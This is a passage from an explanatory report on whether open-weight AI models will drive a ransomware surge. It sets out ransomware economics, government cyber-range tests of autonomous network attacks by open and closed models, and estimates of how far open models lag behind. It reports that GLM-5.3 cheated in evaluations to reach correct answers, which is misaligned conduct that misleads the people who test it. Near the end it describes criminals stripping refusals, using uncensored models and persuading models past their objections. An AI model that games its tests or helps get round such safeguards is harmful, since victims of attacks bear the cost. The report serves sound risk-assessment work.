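# Open-weight AI models and the risk of a ransomware wave

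## Ransomware, open-weight models and the forecast of a wave

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's data, usually by encrypting it, so that criminals can demand money to unlock it. The word also refers to the crime itself. An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. During 2026 some open-weight models became able to attack simulated computer networks without human help, and several security researchers and AI executives concluded that a surge of real attacks would follow. Ransomware is an obvious place to look for that surge because criminals already use it to make money from break-ins at companies on a large scale.

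### How a ransomware operation works

*Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, traces the modern form of ransomware to 2013, when the gang behind CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency. Early ransomware mostly locked single computers. Gangs later moved on to whole company networks, where they could demand much larger ransoms.

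Few ransomware criminals carry out a whole attack themselves. Most attacks start with criminals collecting access in bulk and choosing their victims afterwards. They scan the internet for devices with known, unpatched flaws, try common passwords, or buy logins stolen by other criminals, typically for less than $100 each. Initial access brokers buy these openings in batches, test which ones work, look up the size and value of the company behind each, and resell the good ones for thousands of dollars.

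The buyer is often an affiliate, a criminal who carries out attacks with a ransomware group's software and pays the group a share of the proceeds. This arrangement is called ransomware-as-a-service. The group runs a web portal where the affiliate gets a fresh copy of the ransomware with its own encryption keys. Many groups also provide a chat system for negotiating and a leak site where affiliates publish data stolen from victims who refuse to pay. The affiliate handles the break-in. When an affiliate of the group LockBit attacked Royal Mail, the British postal company, LockBit at first denied responsibility and changed its account only after working out which affiliate had done it. Other gangs do more of the work in-house. Conti, now defunct, paid most of its operators a salary plus commission. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), an assessment of online crime by the European police agency Europol, lists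 Cl0p among the closed groups whose members write their own software and carry out the attacks themselves.

Ransomware groups used to keep about 45% of each ransom, according to NCSC and NCA. By 2023 that share was falling, partly because groups were competing for the affiliates who carry out their attacks and partly because affiliates were doing more of the work. Europol found that affiliates of Qilin, a leading group, now keep 80–85%. The software is cheap. One seller offered the source code of a ransomware family for $2,000, and the code of LockBit and Conti has leaked, so anyone can get it. The scarce and expensive part of an attack therefore seems to be the person who can get from a stolen login to control of a whole network, and an AI model that could do some of that person's work would matter far more than one that could write ransomware.

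As companies got better at recovering from locked systems, criminals turned to double extortion, in which they copy the data before locking it, then demand money both to unlock it and to keep the copies private. Europol reports that many victims are now more willing to pay to prevent publication than to unlock their data, and some gangs skip the locking altogether when the victim is a law firm or a health service. Paying does not guarantee that the gang will delete its copies. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) describes how MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a group known as The Gentlemen to delete its stolen data. The group later began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too.

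Victims pay in cryptocurrency, which the criminals split up and pass through several exchanges to hide the trail, then convert to ordinary money. The NCSC and NCA called the share of victims who pay "quite low", which helps explain why gangs gain access to so many systems and sort through them later.

### Open and closed weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers plus the software to run it. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps that file, and everyone else uses the model by sending requests to servers run by the developer or its partners. The developer of an open-weight model puts the file on the internet. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose training data and code are also public. Most of what people call open-source AI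 is open-weight, because the developer releases neither the training data nor the training code.

Open weights have large everyday benefits. People without hundreds of millions of dollars to spend on training can adapt a leading model to a minority language or a specialised job and run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone else. Outside researchers can also study the model closely and find its flaws.

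Agents are the form of AI that matters most for attacks on networks. An agent is a model connected to software tools that pursues a task over many steps, reading each result before choosing the next action. It can carry out an attack that a chatbot could only explain to a criminal, and try something else if the attack fails. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a March 2026 column about closed models then nearing release, already described the main worry, that attackers with agents can expand by buying computing power where they once had to find people.

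Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, and only some of them remain when a model's weights are published. Trained refusals remain because they are part of the weights. Filters on requests and answers, customer monitoring and account bans belong to the service around the model, so they do not affect someone who runs the model privately. The refusals also offer limited protection, because anyone who has the weights can alter them. Bengio and colleagues judge the safeguards of open-weight models much easier to remove than those of closed ones. The developer also cannot recall a release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but private copies remain, and nobody can make their owners install a corrected version.

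In the mid-2026 essay *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that customer logs may be the most important safeguard lost when attackers use open-weight models. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, while Mythos is a closed model from Anthropic. Defenders could learn from the record of methods, goals and targets that attackers left on the developer's servers when they used a closed model, but running an open-weight model leaves no such record. The argument is plausible, though Saxe gives no figures for how many criminals the logs had deterred.

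The marginal risk of an open release is the harm it adds to what closed models, older open models and ordinary tools already make possible. Attackers can already do considerable harm with these. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes how a lone and rather careless hacker used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases, each adding an acceptably small risk, can together add a large risk.

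### What would count as a wave

A ransomware wave is a sustained rise in the number or severity of ransomware attacks above the earlier trend. The two should be measured separately because one can rise without the other. If attacks took much less time and money, gangs might target thousands of small firms that were never worth an affiliate's time, and the number of attacks would rise sharply while the typical loss fell. More skilled attackers might instead shut down hospitals and pipelines more often, with little change in the number of attacks.

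Ransomware attacks are usually counted by the victims that gangs name on their leak sites, and by that measure the third quarter of 2026 was the worst on record. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, gives a total of 2,830 from the security company Check Point. Coker reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks, 27% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. Together, those percentages imply that claimed attacks grew by about 27% over the three quarters to June, then by the same percentage in the third quarter alone.

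That could be the start of a wave, but gangs' own claims are an unreliable measure of attacks. Victims had confirmed only 247 of Comparitech's 2,627 attacks. A group called DeadLock posted most of its victims in one batch in July, and these were apparently old cases. Victims who pay also do not appear on the leak sites, so the count rises when a smaller share of them pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same. For example, if gangs hit 1,000 organisations in a quarter and 300 pay, 700 names appear. If gangs hit another 1,000 in the next quarter and only 200 pay, 800 names appear, a rise of 14% with no increase in attacks. This matters for the 2026 figures because Pogorelec also reports that fewer victims were paying.

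Severity is harder still to track. Comparitech put the average demand in the third quarter at $602,400, but victims may refuse to pay. The Swiss train maker Stadler Rail refused the largest known demand of the quarter, $12.3 million, and the state of Berlin refused one of $2.3 million. Ransoms paid, days of lost operation and harm to the public would be better measures. Average demands don't capture disruption like that after the May 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, when, according to the NCSC and NCA, some surgeons went looking for patients who had already had their operations.

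A reasonable test would be whether attacks or losses stay clearly above the earlier growth trend for, say, a full year. Single months are too noisy. Check Point's count, for example, fell by a fifth from August to September 2026, from 1,042 to 824.

Even a rise that passed this test might have little to do with open weights. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point attributes the record to steady activity by established gangs and a wider pool of new ones. In the third quarter, 117 ransomware brands claimed a victim, up from 91 in the second. Coker mentions AI as a possible explanation. The counts alone do not show which explanation is right, and AI might be the reason new gangs appeared.

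### The forecast as six claims

The forecast that open-weight models will cause a wave is easiest to examine as a chain:

1. Open-weight models become capable enough to do a substantial part of the work of an attack.
2. Their safeguards do not hold once the weights are public.
3. Attacks become cheaper, in money, time or skill.
4. Criminals adopt the models.
5. Defences do not improve as fast as attacks do.
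6. Enough victims keep paying to make the extra attacks worthwhile.

The forecast depends on all six claims being true. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all six together only about a 26% chance (0.8⁶). Saxe argues at length that capable models are now available to attackers without supervision, and expects a black market to develop in running them for other criminals. He does not discuss whether victims will pay.

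Each of the six is a matter of degree. Defences may improve at banks but not at small-town councils, and the wave would then fall on the councils. Attacks could keep growing even if payment rates dropped sharply, as long as the cost of an attack dropped further. A broken link would rule out only open-weight models as a cause, since criminals have other sources of AI. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets already sell access to closed models whose safeguards have been bypassed.

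### Who expects what

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) on 22 June. The heads of the agencies warned that AI "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats", lowers the barriers for attackers, and leaves defenders ever less time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. They expected the change within months. Their advice was mostly familiar: to patch faster, replace unsupported systems, restrict access, rehearse for a breach, and use AI in defence.

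The warning from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. It did not mention ransomware or open weights, and it gave no figures. It therefore adds official support for the claims about capability and cost, but does not address whether ransomware gangs will adopt the models or whether victims will pay. Four days later, Uren connected the warning to open-weight models, arguing that these had come close enough to the frontier that governments could no longer keep dangerous capabilities from criminals. But Uren thought at the time that such models sped up expert attackers and could not yet run a whole campaign on request.

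People at the AI companies have been at least as emphatic. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, puts open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier in cyber capability. But he rejects the idea that defenders must lose the race, and thinks AI may eventually favour them if they move quickly. OpenAI sells some of the defensive tools he recommends, which is a reason for some caution about the claims of urgency but does not refute them.

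Several people who study cybercriminals expect a less dramatic change. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios in July 2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, both closed, because open models took considerable expertise and computing power to run. This objection to the claim about adoption weakens as open models become easier to run. In *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026*, Connolly (2026) doubts the capability of AI attackers more generally, because Iran and Russia have recently struck data centres with physical weapons when a cyberattack would have been more precise and probably cheaper. This is weak evidence. A state at war may simply want the building destroyed, and its choice of weapon shows little about what a gang could do to a badly defended company.

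SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, made the most careful sceptical assessment, *LLMs & Ransomware*, in December 2025, before the open-weight releases that alarmed Saxe. Its analysts found that AI was accelerating ransomware operations but not transforming them. They expected "incremental but rapid" gains and thought the top gangs would move to models they could run themselves. This view is closer to the alarmed one than it sounds, because a wave as defined above requires only enough additional attacks of the familiar kind.

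## How well open-weight models attack networks in tests

The forecast's first claim is that open-weight models can do much of the work of an attack. Testers check this mainly on simulated targets, and much of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models before and after release. By December 2026, an open-weight model had taken over a small simulated company network without human help in three out of ten attempts in AISI's tests. The network had antivirus software and other basic protections, but nobody was defending it.

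### Short tasks and cyber ranges

AISI uses two kinds of test. In a short task, the model has to show one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which came out in July 2026, the testers set 70 of these at four levels of difficulty. The 18 easiest would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, while the eight hardest would normally need someone with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes.)

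A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people test attack or defence. A model acting as an agent has to get from a starting point to a goal by taking over one machine after another. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, AISI estimates. The designers planted a chain of flaws, so there is always a path to the goal. A model usually gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and AISI records how many steps it completes on average and how often it reaches the end.

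Short tasks show whether a model has the skills. A range also shows whether it can follow a plan for hours and recover when something fails, which is closer to what an affiliate does between buying a stolen login and controlling the whole network. But ranges produce much less data. Seventy tasks with five attempts each make 350 attempts, compared with ten runs on one network, and AISI treats its range comparisons as the weaker evidence for this reason. A run that stops halfway is also hard to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill for the next step or may have lost track of its plan.

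### Turning scores into months

The open-closed lag is the time between the release of the first frontier closed-weight model to reach a given score and the release of the first open-weight model to roughly match it. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On AISI's short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so the lag was four months. On the ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so the lag was just under seven months.

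A lag in months is more useful to defenders than a difference in scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier open-weight model, scored 40% on a set of security puzzles where OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Defenders could not tell from those scores how long it would be before anyone could download a model as good as GPT-5.

The essay *How far behind are open models?* explains one weakness of the calculation, which is that the first model to pass a given score will often have been a little lucky. If testers run more closed models than open ones, the closed models get more chances to pass early by luck, and the lag looks longer than it is.

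The same essay points out that a lag can be dated to its start or its end. OpenAI's o1-preview passed one threshold in September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 passed it 4.3 months later. That could be the gap as of September 2024 or as of R1's catching up, and the choice matters when the frontier is moving unevenly. AISI's July figure measures how much earlier closed models had reached the level of July's best open model. It could not measure how long open developers would need to match the newest closed models, because they had not done it yet.

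Release dates also depend on companies' decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). If a company holds back a finished model for three months, the lag measured from its release will be three months shorter, even though open developers have become no faster.

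### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

The July tests covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models that AISI thought most likely to lead in attack skills. AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months. It had earlier estimated 6 to 10 months from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seemed to have shrunk.

GLM-5.2 kept up with the February closed models at all four difficulty levels of the short tasks. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The range results were less even. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on long attacks, so the 4-to-7-month figure describes only the best open model.

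A larger reason for caution was that the closed models in the comparison all dated from February 2026 or earlier, before two closed models made a big jump in April. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 soon did it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview was completing it in 6 of 10 runs. That version was also the first model to finish another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). AISI said that its July estimate of the lag did not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

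### Kimi K3

The first evidence on that came later the same month. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together between those dates, and CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two strongest closed models had completed it in 6 and 7 of 10. The two agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in.

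The other test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a full exploit (a working way to take advantage of a flaw) for each. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top US models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not reach the hardest milestone, making the target run code of the attacker's choosing, for any of the flaws, whereas the best closed models reached it for 20 on average. In September OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the benchmark.

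Estimates of how far Kimi K3 lagged behind can depend more on the choice of threshold than on anything else. The lag was about three months, from April to July, when measured by the first complete run of The Last Ones. It couldn't be calculated for the hardest milestone on ExploitBench, because no open model in the comparison had reached it.

Ransomware gangs rarely need a new exploit to get into a network, so the weak result on ExploitBench is less reassuring than it looks. The scarcer skill is moving through the network afterwards, and Kimi K3 was clearly better at this than any open model AISI had tested before.

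### Irregular and Epoch AI

Irregular, a company that tests the attack skills of AI models, ran Kimi K3 on its own machines and gave it three sets of tests. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved several difficult short tasks. Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages of these challenges but never finished one. Kimi K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, which requires finding new flaws in real targets.

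At the end of 2025, every model with a public result had scored zero on CyScenarioBench. Closed models began to solve challenges in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed within months, so this lag is also short. Irregular thinks open models still trail the best closed ones mostly because they are less reliable over long runs, and much less because they lack security knowledge. GLM-5.2's early pace and later stall on The Last Ones fit that explanation.

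Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and it got further than Kimi K3 in developing exploits. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that it could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, an ability they had first seen in Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells competing models and has argued for caution about releases like this one, but an experiment at the research group Epoch AI supports the finding. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe giving GLM-5.3 security fixes that the maker of a popular browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working exploits for six releases of the browser.

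GLM-5.3's test results need checking, however. The model succeeded at multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests, but *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in separate evaluations it broke its instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating. A benchmark that checks only final answers would count those as successes. Faking a result is harder on a cyber range, where the model has to take control of the machines.

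Epoch AI has the most systematic estimate from outside government of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, based on an index that combines many security benchmarks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview. That does not quite fit Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview, though an index of many skills can easily differ by a few months from a judgement about one skill.

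Open models seem to be further behind in attack skills than they are overall. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months on its general index since January. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's research, dates the security estimate to 16 October, about a week before Moonshot launched its next model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on protected networks

The Last Ones had become too easy for the best closed models, and it never resembled a company that had followed basic security advice. AISI therefore built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares the two models on three of these ranges. Mythos 5 was among the best closed models when Anthropic released it in June 2026.

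The first range in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) is Doing Life, a small company network with live antivirus on every machine. Its designers switched off the weaker ways of logging in and had the machines sign their traffic cryptographically. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed all 23 in 3 of 10 attempts and reached step 20 on average. Mythos 5 completed them in 2 of 10 and reached step 19 on average.

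In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no passwords, and its only target is a website that the designers deliberately left vulnerable. The machines behind the website are patched, and user accounts have fewer privileges. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed this version once in ten attempts, and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. The third range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, and reviewers knew of no way in. Both models failed all 12 of their attempts there.

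Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot had released it, while Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards off. The result is a little surprising because *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits. AISI did not test exploit writing this time. Apparently a model whose exploit writing has been limited can still get through a network full of known weaknesses.

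Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in late October, about four and a half months after Mythos 5, but at first only Moonshot could run it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives 4 November as the planned date for the weights, which would make the lag nearly five months. Both lags fall within the earlier range, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Open developers had also taken about half a year to match the jump that Mythos Preview set off in April, a kind of jump that could not be predicted from the July figure.

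### The closed frontier in December 2026

A week before the Kimi results, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two closed OpenAI models took over the hardest range in every run they completed. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 could not take over that range. AISI had switched off the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards, so customers using the public versions would not get the same results.

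AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, and AISI expected it to stay unsolved for much longer than it did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. The five hours in the headline was its fastest run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours. Both models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

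Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that these models can spread through a well-built network, but weaker evidence that they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately.

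Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, which GPT-6 Astra solved every time just a few months later. When models improve this abruptly, one that is four or five months behind can have no chance against a network that a newer model always breaks into. The next open-weight models could also improve just as suddenly.

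### What ten attempts can show

Newspaper headlines announced that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5. A score of 3 out of 10 against 2 out of 10 is thin evidence for that, and a confidence interval shows how thin. The interval gives the true success rates that fit reasonably well with the observed result. The Wilson method suits small samples. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

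(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With 3 successes in 10 attempts, this comes to 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. The same calculation for the other results gives:

| Range | Model | Successes | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Doing Life | Claude Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| Doing Life Advanced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
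| Doing Life Advanced | Claude Mythos 5 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Zero Energy | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 of 12 | 0–24% |
| Zero Energy | Claude Mythos 5 | 0 of 12 | 0–24% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

On Doing Life, the two intervals overlap almost completely. Kimi K3.1 Pro's true success rate could be twice that of Mythos 5, or half, and ten attempts each would often produce results like these. A model with a true success rate of 20% will succeed 3 or more times out of 10 in about a third of such tests. If the true rates were 30% and 20%, AISI would need roughly 290 attempts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The average number of steps is better evidence that the models are close, because failed runs also count towards it.

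Small samples are enough to show a large difference. The intervals for the OpenAI models on Zero Energy are far from those for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the best closed models were clearly ahead in December. The July comparison on The Last Ones is also fairly solid, because two models with the same true success rate would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 out of 10 against 1 out of 10 only about 2% of the time.

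Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's true success rate on Doing Life were only 11%, the bottom of its interval, ten independent attempts would still give about a 69% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.89¹⁰). AISI put the cost of a successful run at about $42. On a real network, though, the attempts would not be independent, because the first failure might alert someone who could close the route before the second attempt.

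Another limit on these numbers is that AISI made all ten attempts on one network, Doing Life. The intervals account for chance variation between runs on that network but don't measure how typical it is, and no formula corrects for that.

### What the ranges leave out

The tests' biggest omission is active defenders. On AISI's ranges, nobody watches the network, cuts off an infected machine or resets a stolen password. The model is also not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, so it can try noisy methods that might get a real attack stopped within minutes. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team responding to them. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that AISI warned that the two Doing Life ranges did not necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

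There is some evidence that avoiding detection is a separate skill that improves more slowly than attacking networks. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of short network-attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks about evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. If open models follow the same path, they may be able to take over undefended networks well before they can stay hidden on defended ones.

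Unlike banks, dental practices usually have nobody watching their networks at night, so a test range with antivirus but no defenders is a reasonable imitation of their networks. The tests therefore support a forecast of more attacks on small organisations better than one of more attacks on large, well-protected companies.

AISI's ranges are also smaller than most company networks, and they have no cloud services or real employees. Thesis9 points out that a larger network is harder to navigate but offers more openings, and that employees make mistakes an attacker can use.

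On The Last Ones and Doing Life, the model starts inside the network, so those tests leave out the break-in. That would be a serious gap for most kinds of attack, but it matters less for ransomware because initial access brokers already sell this kind of access. A bigger problem is that the test networks contain planted routes to full control. Real networks often have a chain of weaknesses that leads from an ordinary login to full control, but not always, and a real attacker can spend days looking for a route that isn't there. Only Zero Energy tests for this, and no open-weight model has solved it.

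### Why open models may be better than their scores

AISI said in July that its setup probably underestimated open models slightly, because the testers had not looked for the settings and supporting software that would suit each model best. Criminals who plan to use a model for months have good reason to do that work. With access to the weights, they can also train the model further on examples of attacks.

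Token limits can also lower a model's score. A model that reasons at length may run out of tokens on a range while it is still making progress, so its score reflects the limit as well as its ability. CAISI's figures for Kimi K3 come from runs limited to 100 million tokens, while AISI allowed 200 million in the December tests. An attacker can use as many tokens as the likely ransom justifies.

These comparisons also make closed models look more useful to criminals than they are. In both the July and December tests of Kimi models, the testers turned off the closed models' safeguards to find out what the models could do, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro attempted the attacks as released. For an outsider planning an attack, open models must therefore lag by less than the published figures, and for some tasks the open model may already be better.

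None of this is likely to explain the results on Zero Energy. Better settings might raise 3 successes out of 10 to 5, but they would be unlikely to raise 0 out of 12 to 12.

### The forecast for 2027

Martin cites an NCSC assessment that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models sometime in 2027. If the NCSC is right, anyone will be able to download a model that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy.

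The lag supports the forecast. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. Open-weight models would match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027 if the lag is four to seven months, or in September if it is ten months, the top of AISI's 2025 range. The forecast would fail only if open developers took more than 13 months, longer than any lag AISI or Epoch AI has reported for attack skills.

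That forecast extrapolates from only a handful of models, and the jump to Zero Energy could be harder to copy than the previous one. It also assumes that the leading open-weight developers, which are mostly Chinese, will keep publishing their best models once those can break into well-built networks. They might stop, and Moonshot's decision to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's exploit writing suggests that at least one of them is considering it. On technical grounds alone, though, defenders would be unwise to count on having more than about six months.

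## What open weights give criminals that closed models do not

An open-weight model that can take over a company network adds to the risk only if criminals could not already get the same help elsewhere. In 2026 many criminals were already getting that help from closed models, which they used to break into real networks despite the safeguards. The risk from publishing a model's weights therefore depends on how much harder a criminal's work is with a closed model than with an open one.

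### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step test of marginal risk. The analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, since a lone hacker and a state agency have very different resources. The analyst then describes the harm that happens without open models and the defences already in place. The last three steps are to look for evidence that open models add to the harm, assess how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions behind the answer.

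Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, and found that most had not shown what open models added to the existing risk. Their cybersecurity example was software that finds flaws automatically. Attackers had used free tools of this kind for years, and as of February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence that criminals had succeeded in automating the work with open models. Attackers have since used open models in real break-ins. It is still true, as the paper noted, that a closed developer can see its customers' requests but may be unable to tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security tester doing the same job.

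How much an open model helps criminals depends on what it is compared with. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a bigger advance over the models anyone could download in January 2026 than over Kimi K3, which came out in July. The comparison with closed models depends on how many attacks their safeguards prevent. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year with closed models and the safeguards stop 100. If all those criminals switched to an equally good open model, at most 100 more attacks would succeed. If the safeguards had been stopping 600, the switch could add up to 600. Neither figure counts attacks by people whom the risk of being caught had deterred. Nobody knows what share of attacks the safeguards stop, because developers can count only the misuse they notice.

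If the safeguards on closed models barely work, open weights add little to what criminals can already do. The marginal risk of an open model can therefore rise as closed developers get better at stopping criminals, even if the open model itself doesn't change.

### What changes once the weights are public

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, but Moonshot could not do this with Kimi K3, whose weights are open. *Cybercrime in the age of AI*, a report from the security vendor ThreatDown, describes how Anthropic withdrew two closed models in June 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. In response, Anthropic switched both off for every customer, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

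Anthropic's investigations give some idea of what is lost when a developer can no longer monitor users or ban accounts. The company disrupted operations including a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and break-ins by hackers affiliated with ShinyHunters, an extortion group, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026).

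Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) adds that the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse involved Fable or the Mythos-class models, which are its strongest. Perhaps the tighter controls on those models work. But the attackers may not have needed stronger models, or Anthropic may have missed some cases. Its report also covers only the most notable ones.

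The last change is that users can remove the model's trained refusals. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive this, but an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) judged the methods immature. Most criminals don't have to remove the refusals themselves. In July 2026 ThreatDown found 6,644 models on the hosting site Hugging Face whose publishers advertised them as free of such limits. New ones were appearing about three times as fast as at the end of 2025.

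Together these models had 22 million downloads in 30 days, but that figure is weak evidence about ransomware. Hobbyists and researchers also download them, one person may download many, and a model that runs on a home computer is far smaller than the ones that took over test networks.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, a Cisco Talos study of records that hackers accidentally left exposed online, describes two hackers who ran into refusals. One, who knew little about programming, was building a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The model objected once the purpose became clear, but by then it had supplied a basic version. After that, the hacker had to persuade it again whenever the tool needed fixing. The other hacker switched to an uncensored model after a refusal and completed the task. Refusals slowed the first hacker but stopped neither. An attacker who needs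 an agent to work through the night without objecting would gain more from removing them.

### The case that open weights add little

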